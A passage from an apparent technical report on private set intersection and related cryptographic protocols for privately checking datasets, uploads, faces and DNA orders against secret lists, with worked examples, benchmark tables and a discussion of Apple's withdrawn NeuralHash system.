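In the example above, suppose the list holder's key is again 5 and the dataset holder chooses r = 3 for its item 3. The dataset holder sends 3^3, which is 4 modulo 23, and gets back 4^5, which is 12. For the numbers in this example, raising to the fourth power undoes cubing, so the dataset holder computes 12^4, which is 13 modulo 23. The item matches because 13 is on the masked list, 13 and 4, that the list holder has already sent. The item 2 becomes 9, which is not on the masked list.

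For a list the size of the IWF's, with 3.2 million fingerprints, the masked list would be a single download of about 100 MB at 32 bytes per value. After that, each new file needs only one short exchange. According to *DKVE* (2026), a paper on encrypted messaging, RFC 9497 specifies how to build OPRFs that work together across different software, including on elliptic curves. It also covers a verifiable kind, in which the key holder proves that it used the right key. Without this proof, a list holder could answer one developer with a wrong key, and that developer's check would find nothing.

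A key used for everyone is also a more attractive target, because anyone who steals it can test guesses against the masked list in private, just as with plain hashes. SecureDNA, the DNA-screening system, therefore splits its key across several servers.

### Faster protocols for two large sets

Raising numbers to large powers is slow. With a million items on each side, the Diffie-Hellman protocol takes about four million such operations. One processor core using elliptic curves could plausibly do 20,000 a second, so the work would take about 200 seconds. The parties would also send each other about 100 MB. Later protocols need only a small number of these operations.

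One family of protocols uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender does not learn which one the receiver picked, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. To compare two numbers, the list holder prepares two random strings for each binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1. The dataset holder uses oblivious transfer to pick the strings that match the digits of its own number, then combines them. The list holder combines the strings for its number and sends the result. The two results are the same if the numbers are equal, but if even one digit differs, the list holder's result looks random to the dataset holder.

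The parties can use ordinary hashing, which is very fast, to extend about a hundred real oblivious transfers into millions. They also sort their items into bins so they compare each item with only a few others. The method takes little computation, but the parties have to send a lot of data for each item.

More recent protocols reduce the traffic by packing a whole set into one block of numbers. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) defines this structure, called an oblivious key-value store. An encoding procedure takes item-value pairs and produces a list of numbers. A decoding procedure takes that list and an item, and returns the item's value. If the values are random, the list does not reveal which items went into it. Decoding an item outside the set gives a meaningless number.

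The fastest of these protocols combine the store with vector oblivious linear evaluation (vector-OLE). This is a preliminary exchange that gives the dataset holder two long lists of random numbers, u and w, and gives the list holder a third list, v, and a single secret number Δ. In every position,

w = uΔ + v

The dataset holder encodes its set in a store P, with each item's hash as its value, and sends u + P. The random numbers in u hide P. The list holder multiplies what it receives by Δ and adds v, which gives

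(u + P)Δ + v = w + PΔ

For each listed item y, the list holder decodes this sum at y and subtracts Δ times the hash of y. If y is in the dataset, P decodes to that hash, so the terms with Δ cancel and leave the value w decodes to at y, which the dataset holder can also compute because it has w. If y is not in the dataset, a multiple of Δ remains, and the result matches none of the dataset holder's values. The list holder sends a hash of each result, and the dataset holder looks for the ones it can reproduce. The method requires decoding to be a simple sum of selected entries, so that decoding u, v, w and P separately or together gives the same result.

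Rindal and Schoppmann, in *VOLE-PSI*, built a protocol of this kind and reported that protection against malicious parties added almost no overhead. *Revisiting OKVS-based OPRF and PSI* later showed that this protection was weaker than researchers had thought. It identifies a flaw in an existing security proof and gives practical attacks that let a malicious party evaluate the keyed hash on more items than the proof allowed. The attacks are related to "overfitting", which means packing extra items into the store. A list holder that limits how many items a developer may test would therefore need to leave a safety margin.

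The two families are now converging. *Just-in-Time-OPRFs and a Modular Framework for Fast Private Set Intersection* (Bellare, Ranjan and Riepel, 2026) derives protocols based on oblivious transfer and on vector-OLE from the same building block. *Faster Than Ever* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of oblivious transfers with one encoding of a key-value store. The rest of the protocol is hashing and simple bit operations, and it has versions for semi-honest and malicious parties.

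### A few items against a long list

These protocols process the whole list again for every check, which wastes computation when one party has four items and the other has a million. Homomorphic encryption can avoid this. It lets people add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the owner of the key can then decrypt the result.

One can check whether a number is on a list by subtracting it from every entry and multiplying the differences together. The product is zero only if the number is on the list. If the list contains 3 and 13, checking 3 gives 0 × 10 = 0, and checking 2 gives 1 × 11 = 11.

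Chielle and Maniatakos, in *Recurrent Private Set Intersection for Unbalanced Databases*, presented in February 2025, check for a match under encryption. The list holder encrypts its list once and sends it to the other party, which cannot read it. The other party uses the encrypted list to compute a product that is zero if its own item is on the list, adds a random number to the result and sends it back. The list holder decrypts it but sees only a random number. In a last step, which uses the other party's encryption, they remove the random number and scramble any result other than zero, so the other party learns only whether its item matched.

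Multiplying a million encrypted differences would be far too slow. So the list holder puts each entry into one of four slots that hash functions assign to it, and the other party checks only the four slots where its item could be. After the set-up, the work needed for a check depends on the number of items being checked, not the length of the list.

### Published running times

Chielle and Maniatakos timed their protocol and several older ones on the same laptop-class processor, for a fast network (10 Gbit/s) and a slower one (100 Mbit/s). The table shows their results for checks of four items, plus two results for a million items on each side, one from Rindal and Schoppmann and one from *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022). Those two come from other machines, so small differences between the rows mean little. A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.

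| Protocol | Items | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer, 2016 protocol (Chielle and Maniatakos) | about 1 million and 4 | 1.67 s fast, 6.46 s slower | 57 MiB |
| Homomorphic encryption, older protocol (Chielle and Maniatakos) | about 1 million and 4 | 1.21 s set-up, then 2.21 s fast, 2.81 s slower | 5.6 MiB |
| Homomorphic encryption, repeated checks (Chielle and Maniatakos) | 911,705 and 4 | set-up 0.32 s fast, 2.48 s slower; then 0.03 s or 0.24 s | 25 MiB set-up, then 0.7 MiB |
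| Vector-OLE, semi-honest (*Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE*) | 1,048,576 each | 0.37 s | 24.5 MB |
| Vector-OLE, malicious (Rindal and Schoppmann) | 1,048,576 each | 6.2 s | under 59 MB |

Vector-OLE is the obvious choice for two large sets. With a million items on each side, the newer protocol takes 0.16 seconds on four processor threads, compared with the previous best of two seconds. Sending the protocol's 24.5 MB of data at 100 Mbit/s takes about two seconds, much longer than the computing, so the network matters more than the processor at these speeds.

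Homomorphic encryption does more computing to send less data, so its advantage is greatest on slow connections and with very small checks. The repeated-check protocol sends 0.7 MiB to check four items but 10.6 MiB to check 64, and the older homomorphic protocol sends less than that for 64. The IWF's list would fit in an encrypted table four times the size of the one Chielle and Maniatakos tested. Set-up would then require sending about 100 MiB, but each later check would use the same resources as with the smaller table.

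### Counts and thresholds

The Diffie-Hellman protocol can reveal only the number of matches if the list holder shuffles the values in step 2 before returning them. The dataset holder can then count the matches but can't tell which of its items matched. For a regulator to receive the count, either the regulator or the list holder must take the dataset holder's role in the protocol.

A count can still reveal individual items to a party that runs the check repeatedly. If the party runs it again with one extra file and the count goes up by one, that file is on the other party's list. Limiting the number of runs and requiring a minimum set size both help.

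It is harder to reveal only whether the number of matches passes a threshold. OpenMined's author knew of no way to make the Diffie-Hellman protocol return only whether there are any matches, but Circuit-PSI can. For each item, the two parties each get a random-looking bit, and the two bits differ only if there is a match. Neither party can learn anything from its own bits. The parties then feed both sets of bits into a general method for secure computation, which can add up the matches and reveal only whether there are more than, say, ten. This is less efficient than ordinary PSI, though *Blazing Fast PSI* made an earlier circuit protocol six times faster.

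Circuit-PSI could let a publisher and a developer learn whether a document copies enough of a passage to meet a threshold, such as Reflection AI's 30%, but not which common phrases the two texts share. NIST describes a related calculation, in which two organisations learn the total wages of the people on both their lists but not who those people are. A publisher could similarly learn how many words of its catalogue are in a dataset, but not which titles they come from.

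With more than two parties, a threshold can also be the minimum number of parties that hold an item. For example, a hotline could learn which listed images are in at least three developers' datasets without learning which developers have them.

### Checking one prompt or upload

If an AI service checked the pictures users upload by sending their fingerprints to a hotline, the hotline could test guesses about what people upload, including pictures that are not on its list.

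An OPRF prevents this and is fast enough to run while a user waits. If the service already has the masked list, a lookup takes one message in each direction and a few operations that a processor finishes in about a millisecond, so most of the wait is network delay. Chielle and Maniatakos's protocol takes longer, about a quarter of a second on their slower network. They designed it for a similar task, in which companies check the links in each incoming email against a list of malicious websites.

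If a phone doesn't have room for the whole masked list, it can reveal the first few bits of its item's hash and download only the entries that begin with the same bits. Sorting 3.2 million entries by their first 12 bits gives 4,096 groups of fewer than 800 entries each, so a lookup downloads about 25 kB. The list holder learns which group the item falls into, which might be enough to confirm a suspicion about a particular user.

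Private information retrieval avoids that leak by letting someone fetch a database entry without the server learning which one. In the simplest schemes, the server has to process the entire database for every request, since skipping an entry would show that the user didn't want it. Some newer schemes do most of this processing in advance. Private retrieval alone protects the user but not the database, so a service with a secret list would combine it with an OPRF.

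### Removing duplicates from private training sets

The closest uses of these protocols on AI data are for removing duplicates, not finding forbidden items, when several organisations train a language model together without pooling their data. In this arrangement, called federated learning, each participant trains on its own records and sends only the changes in the model to a central server. If two participants have the same record, the model trains on it twice and is more likely to memorise it. Even datasets with a single owner can have many duplicates. Earlier researchers found one 61-word sequence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text.

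*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) uses PSI to remove duplicate records across participants' datasets. The protocol arranges the participants in a tree. Groups of participants find the records they share, one side deletes its copies, and the groups merge and repeat the process until they have compared every pair of participants. They use a helper, which could be a secure enclave or any server that doesn't collude with the participants. The helper never sees readable records or keys and learns at most how many records match.

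In the largest reported test, 50 participants had 524,288 records each, or 26 million in total, and 30% of the records were duplicates. A version of the protocol using fast symmetric encryption took 1,160 seconds, about 19 minutes. A version using an OPRF took 7,653 seconds, just over two hours, but each participant computed for only 111 seconds instead of 641. In separate training tests with ten participants, removing the duplicates cut training time by up to 28% and improved the models' predictions of text.

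However, everyone had to stay online throughout, and a dropped connection could mean starting again. Wang and colleagues' method lets participants remove duplicates while they train. A key server runs the OPRF with each participant, and a second server compares the resulting tags and decides who will train on each shared record. The others keep their copies in case that participant disconnects. In a test with ten participants and 10,240 short records, mostly haiku-length, finding the duplicates took 2.95 seconds out of a total of 41.8. This was slightly slower than their reimplementation of Abadi and colleagues' method, but recovery after a disconnection was up to 93% faster. The two servers must not collude, because together they could test guesses about the participants' records.

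Checking a dataset against a protected list is nearly the same task as removing duplicates between participants' datasets. The list holder takes the place of one participant, and the dataset holder deletes every match. Participants removing duplicates have little reason to cheat because they all want a better model, but a developer that fears a copyright claim may have a reason to.

### Records that a party leaves out

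Like the perfect go-between, these protocols can compare only what the parties enter, so a dataset holder can leave out files it wants to hide or change one byte of each file before hashing it to prevent a match. Wang and colleagues assume that participants are honest and do not address those who falsely deny having a record. They suggest reputational penalties, or proofs that a participant possesses certain data, as possible defences. PSI on committed inputs goes further by tying the check to a dataset that the developer has already fixed.

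A developer can also misreport the result if it alone learns the matches. The hotline then has to take its word for them, much as NCMEC had to take Amazon's. Letting only the hotline learn the matches solves that problem, but then the developer must trust the hotline to report them honestly.

### How long the secrecy lasts

A list of abuse images or biological hazards may have to stay secret for decades, and anyone who takes part in a check can keep the messages. Someone who later solves the discrete logarithm problem could use those messages to recover the list holder's key.

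In the example with p = 23, the dataset holder sent 8 and got back 16. An attacker who can solve the problem finds that 8^5 is 16 modulo 23, so the list holder's key is 5. The attacker can use this key to unmask the list holder's own values, 13 and 4, and recover the hashed items, 3 and 13. These are still only hashes, but the attacker can now test guesses against them without anyone's help. An OPRF exposes the list holder's key in the same way, but it protects the dataset holder much better because it blinds each item with a new random number. Any item could have produced the blinded value, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which one did.

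A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. News of another danger to existing cryptography came in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They are not publishing their methods. Three American government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had said on 2 December that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use but present no "immediate and widespread threat".

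Neither the companies nor the government named the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST named no algorithms either, although it promised a faster timetable for retiring cryptography that quantum computers could break. It is therefore not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect Diffie-Hellman PSI or OPRFs. Both were already vulnerable to future quantum computers, so a list holder planning a new system has good reason not to depend on them for long-term secrecy. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

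A post-quantum connection would stop outsiders from recording a check, but it would not protect the list holder's masked values from the dataset holder, who receives them anyway. NIST's post-quantum standards cover key exchange and signatures but do not provide a ready replacement for an OPRF. Protocols based on oblivious transfer are easier to upgrade. In a design like Ling and colleagues', engineers would have to replace the small number of initial transfers but could keep the hashing, which accounts for most of the computation.

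Homomorphic PSI depends on a different problem, Ring-LWE, which involves mathematical structures called lattices. Anthropic published findings on lattices in November 2026, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. A group of cryptographers reviewed the findings in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that, for very large problems, solves some versions of Ring-LWE much faster than researchers had thought possible. Against NIST's current lattice standards, it would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

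The new algorithm's advantage grows with a parameter called the degree. NIST's lattice standards use a degree of 256, while Chielle and Maniatakos use 4,096. CIRG's estimate of the attack's difficulty is for the NIST standards, so it does not establish how well homomorphic PSI would resist the attack.

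## Private matching of images and faces that are similar, not identical

Cropping a photograph slightly might change 20 of the 256 bits in its PDQ hash. A direct comparison can allow for that, but exact private set intersection (PSI) can't, because masking destroys any resemblance between two values. With the list holder's key from the earlier example, the neighbouring numbers 2 and 3 become 9 and 13, which doesn't show that the originals were close. Faces are even harder to match because two photographs of the same person taken on different days may have nothing in common pixel by pixel, and recognition software computes a somewhat different template from each.

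One way to match similar images privately is to choose a perceptual hash that usually gives an altered copy the same value as the original, then run ordinary PSI. The other is fuzzy PSI, which finds fingerprints within a set distance of each other. In 2021 Apple designed the best-known system of the first kind, for photographs on people's phones, but never deployed it.

### NeuralHash

Under Apple's plan, each phone would compute a NeuralHash of every photo it uploaded to iCloud. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers that should barely change if someone resizes, recompresses or crops it. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that these numbers are still unsuitable for direct comparison, so the system reduces them to bits. If the picture is treated as a point in space, each bit records which side of a plane the point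 is on. A small edit moves the point only a little, so it usually stays on the same side of every plane.

An edit sometimes pushes a point across a nearby plane, which flips a bit of the hash. NeuralHash has 96 bits, and exact matching needs all of them to agree. If an edit had a 1% chance of flipping each bit, independently of the others, only 0.99^96, or about 38%, of the edited copies would keep the whole hash. Apple could tolerate missed copies because it was looking for accounts with dozens of listed images. They would be a bigger problem for a developer trying to remove every listed image from a dataset.

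### A voucher for every photo

*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol. Apple would mask hashes from child-safety organisations with a secret key k, much as in Diffie-Hellman PSI. It would put the masked values in a table in which each hash has two possible places, and fill the empty places with random values. Every phone would receive the same table as part of its operating system, together with the number g^k, where g is public.

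For each photo, the phone turns the NeuralHash into a number h and looks up the two places where that hash could be. It takes the table entry P from each place, picks two random numbers r and s, and computes

Q = h^r × g^s

L = P^r × (g^k)^s

The phone sends Q to Apple and uses L to lock a small encrypted package, which Apple calls a safety voucher. If the photo is on the list, one of the two entries is h^k and L equals Q^k, so Apple can compute L from Q and open the voucher. If neither entry is h^k, Q^k is unrelated to L and the voucher stays locked.

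This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, like the earlier one. Apple's key is 5 and g is 2, so g^k is 9. The listed item 3 appears in the table as 13. A phone with the same item picks the random numbers r = 3 and s = 2, and gets Q = 16 and L = 6. Apple computes 16^5, which is 6, the same as L, so it can open the voucher. If the phone's item is 2 and it looks up the same entry with the same random numbers, it gets Q = 9 and again L = 6. Apple computes 9^5, which is 8, so it can't open the voucher.

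The phone can't determine which of these happened, because identifying 13 as the masked form of 3 requires k. Apple also sends nothing back, so users can't test guesses about the list.

### Thirty matches before anything opens

Apple could not see the photo by opening a single voucher. The voucher contains a low-resolution copy, which the phone has encrypted with a second key that it uses for the whole account. It also contains one share of that key.

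The shares come from Shamir secret sharing. With a threshold of one, the phone would draw a straight line whose height at zero is the key, and put one point from the line in each voucher. One point is consistent with every possible key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 31 points to determine. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30, so it could decrypt the small copies only when an account had more than 30 matches.

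Apple could still have counted the vouchers that opened and learned, for example, that someone had four matches. To prevent this, phones would occasionally replace a photo's voucher with a dummy that always opened but contained a random share. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about cryptography, gives the example of an account where 95 vouchers open, 25 of them real matches and 70 dummies. Apple can't tell them apart and can't decrypt anything. Once there are more than 30 real matches, it can separate them from the dummies, because each real voucher also contains points on several other hidden curves, which the dummies' random values don't fit.

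Bhowmick and colleagues call the version with dummies "fuzzy threshold PSI". Only the count is fuzzy, and the image hashes must still match exactly.

After decrypting the small copies, Apple would compare them with the list again using a different perceptual hash. An employee would then look at them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

### One in a trillion

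Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Its calculation assumed a worst-case rate of one false match in a million images and a photo library larger than any that existed.

If false matches are independent, the promise holds by a wide margin. A library of a million photos would have one false match on average, and the chance of more than 30 would be about one in 10^34. That chance would reach one in a trillion only for a library of about six million photos.

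The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the photographs in Apple's test and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on all kinds of image. Also, if someone takes 40 nearly identical photos of a sleeping baby and one falsely matches a list entry, most of the others may match it too, and the protocol counts each photo separately. The second hash and the human reviewer would then matter much more than the threshold. They would probably catch the mistake, but the reviewer would have seen the pictures.

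### What the proofs covered

Bhowmick and colleagues proved that a phone that breaks the protocol's rules can learn only the size of the list. They also proved that a server that breaks the rules learns no more about the photos than the protocol would reveal for the list the server put in the table. The proofs rest on standard assumptions, including the difficulty of a problem related to discrete logarithms. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare analysed the core protocol separately and reached the same conclusions.

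Neither proof guarantees a correct result, because a modified phone can withhold photos or send false matches. Apple accepted this because, as the internet security blog Educated Guesswork pointed out, a user who wanted to avoid the check could turn off iCloud Photos.

The proofs also don't establish what is on the list. Apple could have hidden extra hashes in the table's empty places. Decentralized Thoughts suggested that NCMEC certify the real entries and that a zero-knowledge proof show that the rest are random. Apple chose checks outside the protocol. It would publish a short fingerprint of the table for each version of its software, so that users could confirm that they all had the same table. An auditor could visit Apple and verify that it had built the table only from the organisations' hashes.

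Every phone owner would also hold the masked list, which is as vulnerable to a future quantum computer as the values in Diffie-Hellman PSI. Non-matching photos would be better protected because, according to Decentralized Thoughts, they depend only on ordinary symmetric encryption, which should withstand quantum computers if the keys are long enough.

### The objections and the withdrawal

Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that governments would use the system for mass surveillance, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* reported. Apple replied that it would include a hash only if organisations under at least two different governments had supplied it independently. It would also give every user the same list and refuse requests to add other material. Apple said that if a political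 cartoon got onto the list anyway, its human reviewers would recognise the mistake and not report the user.

These are good answers to the fear that one government might secretly tamper with the list, but they are weaker against a government that openly passes a law or a change of mind at Apple. Educated Guesswork noted that nothing in the system stopped Apple from scanning photos that never left the phone. It also found the design puzzling because iCloud photos were not end-to-end encrypted at the time, so Apple could have scanned them on its own servers. One theory was that Apple planned to add such encryption and first needed a way to deal with abuse images.

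Attackers might also have altered harmless pictures to match the list and sent them to someone they wanted to incriminate. Apple's defences were the secrecy of the list, the second hash and the human reviewers.

Apple paused the plan, then dropped it in December 2022. According to Cult of Mac, the company said at the time only that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". It gave fuller reasons the following August, when Gardner (2023), the head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked it to return to the plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had found no practical way to do it without endangering users' security and privacy. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to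 scan for others. He added that other companies' systems had caught innocent parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

Apple had already proposed answers to several of these objections in 2021, so it seems to have changed its judgment of the risks by the time it wrote the letter. It did not report a flaw in the cryptography there.

Most of these reasons apply less to a dataset scraped from the public web than to private photo libraries. In the protocol, a developer could take the phone's place and a hotline could take Apple's. Each image's voucher would then contain its web address instead of a small copy. The hotline would learn the addresses of the matching images and could tell the developer which images to delete. A threshold of 30 would make no sense for abuse images, because even one matters. But such a threshold might suit a publisher and a developer who agree that the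 publisher should learn of a match only when many pages of a book are in the dataset.

### Matching within a distance

*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) presented protocols for privately matching perceptual hashes in encrypted messaging. Some could hide the list of hashes and keep users from learning of matches. One check against a million images took about 27 seconds, and the protocol missed nearly 17% of slightly altered pictures on average. Researchers have since made this kind of matching much faster, at least for some types of data.

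In fuzzy PSI, one party has a set Q and the other a set W, and each item is a list of d numbers. An item q in Q counts as a match if W contains some item w for which

dist(q, w) ≤ δ

where δ is the agreed limit. The parties must also agree how to measure distance. Suppose that two items are (10, 20) and (13, 16), so their coordinates differ by 3 and 4. The largest difference is 4, the sum of the differences is 7, and the straight-line distance is 5. With a limit of 5, the items match by the largest difference and by the straight-line distance but not by the sum.

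A simple approach would be to list every possible item within the distance limit of each real item and run exact PSI on the full lists. If coordinates are whole numbers and the largest allowed difference is 16, each coordinate can take 33 values, so an item with d coordinates has 33^d neighbours. That is 1,089 for two coordinates and about 1.4 trillion for eight. A 256-bit hash has roughly 10^39 neighbours that differ in 30 bits or fewer. Comparing every pair of items avoids listing neighbours, but two sets of 65,536 items have 4.3 billion pairs.

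*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* avoids both problems by sorting items before comparing them. If a hotline and a developer used it, the protocol would have three stages:

1. The parties jointly compute an identifier for each item with a keyed hash. Two items within the limit always get the same identifier, though some distant pairs may share one too.
2. For items with the same identifier, they compare one coordinate at a time. If a listed item has the coordinate 50 and the limit is 16, the hotline sets a keyed hash to return zero for every value from 34 to 66. The developer enters its own coordinate. The result comes out in two random-looking shares, one for each party, so neither can read it. A coordinate of 60 gives shares of zero, and 70 gives shares of a random number.
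3. Each party adds up its shares for all the coordinates, and a private equality test checks whether the total is zero. If it is, the hotline receives the developer's matching item.

The shares are necessary because a party that could read each coordinate's result would learn which parts of two items were close even when the items as a whole did not match.

The choice of which party is the receiver matters more in similarity matching than in exact PSI, where both parties already have any item that matches. In similarity matching, the receiver gets the sender's fingerprint, which may differ slightly from its own. A hotline that doesn't want to give away its fingerprints should therefore be the receiver and then tell the developer which files to delete.

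The hotline has to set 33 values for each coordinate of each item, so the work grows in proportion to the limit and the number of coordinates, rather than exponentially. For large limits, the protocol can use one entry to replace a run of values that begin with the same binary digits. In eight-bit binary, for example, one entry can replace the 16 numbers from 32 to 47, which all begin with 0010. With 4,096 items on each side, eight coordinates and a limit of 1,024, this reduced the data sent from 4.2 GB to 366 MB and the time from 19.7 to 10 seconds.

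The table compares the version without this shortcut to two earlier protocols, by Gao and colleagues (2024) and Dang and colleagues (2025), all run on the same server. Each party has 65,536 items, and the distance between two items is their largest difference in any coordinate.

| Coordinates | Limit | 2026 protocol | Dang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 17 s, 0.9 GB | 707 s, 11.1 GB | 1,196 s, 5.9 GB |
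| 16 | 16 | 42 s, 3.4 GB | 2,945 s, 44.4 GB | 4,638 s, 23.6 GB |
| 16 | 32 | 50 s, 5.5 GB | 3,151 s, 47.9 GB | ran out of memory |

The improvement comes mostly from replacing homomorphic encryption with symmetric operations, which take much less computation. Both parties ran on one machine with a simulated 10 Gbit/s connection. At 100 Mbit/s, sending the 5.5 GB in the last row would take more than seven minutes. The security proofs cover only semi-honest parties.

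### Why this does not yet work for image hashes

All three protocols in the table assume that every item has at least one coordinate in which it is more than twice the limit away from every other item in the same set. The identifiers depend on this assumption, which matters more than the protocols' speed.

Large collections of image fingerprints can't meet the condition that every item be far enough from all the others in at least one coordinate. A PhotoDNA fingerprint has 144 coordinates, each a number between 0 and 255. With a limit of 16, at most eight items can be far enough from all the others in any one coordinate, for instance at 0, 33, 66 and so on up to 231. A set can therefore contain at most 8 × 144 = 1,152 items, while the IWF's list has over three million. PDQ fingerprints can't meet the condition either, because each coordinate is a single bit. Scraped datasets also violate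 it because they contain many near-duplicates, which are close to each other in every coordinate.

*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* acknowledges that suitable limits are hard to choose for real data, and leaves open what happens when the data break the assumption. *Efficient Fuzzy PSI under One-Sided Assumptions* (2026) covers the case where only one party's data must satisfy such a condition. That would help if a list holder could make its own list meet the condition, since it cannot control what a developer has scraped. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) also aims at larger sets, but its experiments use only synthetic data.

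### Searching for a face

To compare faces, software first finds each face in a picture, straightens it and passes it to a neural network, which computes the template. Face templates also don't satisfy the assumption about isolated coordinates. Software commonly scales templates to length one, so every coordinate is between −1 and 1, and two templates can differ by at most 2 in any coordinate. But two templates of the same person may be a distance of about 1 apart. If the limit is set at about 1 to match them, no two templates can differ by more than twice the limit in any coordinate.

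In *Fuzzy Labeled Private Set Intersection with Applications to Private Real-Time Biometric Search* (2021), Uzun, Chung and colleagues converted each face into a string of bits and treated two faces as a match if enough pieces of their strings were identical. Suppose the software compares 64 random selections of 14 bits each. If two pictures of the same person differ in 10% of their bits, each selection has a 23% chance of agreeing completely, so about 15 of the 64 should agree. Two strangers' strings agree on about half their bits, so the chance is one in 16,384 per selection. Requiring two selections to agree would catch nearly every true match, and would falsely match about eight strangers in a million if the selections were independent.

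This replaces a similarity test with many equality tests, which can be done with homomorphic encryption. The protocol also attaches a label, such as a name, to each database entry. The person searching learns the labels of the matching entries and nothing else, and the database owner doesn't learn which face they searched for.

Over a simulated long-distance connection, one search of a million-face database took 1.66 seconds and sent 40.8 MB, after 37.5 seconds of preparation. This was 9 to 25 times faster than the best earlier system on such a connection. When the researchers allowed at most ten false matches over the million entries, the system missed 0.75% of true matches, which was about as accurate as the same matching without encryption.

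*Efficient Fuzzy Labeled PSI from Vector Ring-OLE* (Bui and Cong, 2025) describes an earlier fuzzy labelled PSI protocol as the only one designed for practical use. The paper notes that homomorphic encryption limits the size of the items and labels, and proposes a protocol based on a relative of vector-OLE instead.

The encrypted matching can also add its own errors. Uzun (2026), in *Reliable Homomorphic Matching for Fuzzy Labeled PSI at Scale*, points out that efficient versions accept a small chance of a false match for each record, and that one search tests every record. If that chance were one in a million, a search of a million records would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. In Uzun's tests of a baseline method with a million records, the error rate reached 100%. Uzun's new method repeats the test with fresh randomness and accepts only records that pass every time. Two rounds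 would reduce a one-in-a-million chance per record to one in a trillion. Uzun calculates that two rounds are enough for databases of millions of records and three for billions, and measured no such errors with the new method. Like the fuzzy PSI protocol with secret-shared OPRFs, the method assumes semi-honest parties.

### Iris codes at large scale

The largest private biometric checks have involved irises. World ID, a project that aims to give each person only one digital identity, scans the eyes of everyone who enrols and checks that they have not enrolled before. It turns each iris into a code of 12,800 bits, and a mask marks the bits that an eyelid or reflection has made unusable. Two codes match if they differ in a small enough share of the bits that are usable in both.

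*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this matching with multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read. The method splits each code into random-looking shares among three parties. Each party does most of the comparison on its own shares, and the three exchange short messages to learn whether the difference is below the limit. With eight H100 graphics processors each, the parties made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. The method compares every pair, so it needs no assumption about how far apart the items are. But no two parties may pool their shares, because together they could reconstruct the codes.

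### Faces in a scraped dataset

Before a private face search over scraped images, the developer would have to run a face detector on every picture, including the many with no faces and the crowd scenes with hundreds, and then compute a template for each face. At 1,000 pictures a second, one graphics processor would take about two months to process 5.5 billion images, so 64 could finish in a day. Any face the detector misses, perhaps because it is small, blurred or turned away, is left out of the private comparison. If the parties later switched to a better network for computing templates, the list holder would need the original photographs to recompute its templates.

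Suppose a million people had put their faces on a protected list and each scraped image contained one face. Searching for the faces one at a time with the 2021 protocol would take about 290 years on one connection and send more than 200 petabytes. Multi-party computation looks more realistic. The three-party system would take about 15 days to make the 5.5 quadrillion comparisons if comparing two faces took as long as comparing two iris codes.

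False matches would be a harder problem than computing time. If the list held a million people and one comparison in a million gave a false match, each scraped face would match one person by chance on average, and the check would flag more than half the dataset. To wrongly flag only one scraped face in a thousand, the parties would need a false match rate of one in a billion. They would have to require a closer match between faces, so the check would miss more pictures of people who are on the list, especially those who have aged since they enrolled or who appear in profile.

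Human review could reduce the errors, but a reviewer needs to compare the scraped picture with the enrolled one, and each party holds only one of them. One side would therefore have to show the other a picture for every disputed match. Known abuse images are different because a trained reviewer can usually judge the scraped picture on its own.

If every entry had the same label, meaning "remove this picture", the developer would not receive a name. It would still learn that the person in the picture was on the list, and might recognise them. Computing the templates also raises the legal problem of building a searchable face database. If the software split each template into shares immediately after computing it, no single party would hold such a database, but the developer would still have processed every face in the collection.

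## Screening DNA orders against a hidden list of hazards

DNA is easier to match privately than pictures or faces. Biologists write it as a string made up of four different letters, so software can cut a sequence into short pieces and look for exact matches. SecureDNA, a free system that the Swiss non-profit SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, does this for companies that make DNA to order. Customers may regard their orders as trade secrets, and the list of hazards could help someone make a dangerous virus, so the system keeps each side's data hidden from the other.

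Older screening software looks for sequences that resemble a hazard, and experts then have to review the unclear cases. Baum, Berlips and colleagues designed SecureDNA to run without that review (*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, 2026), partly because laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that print DNA with no expert at hand.

### Building the list

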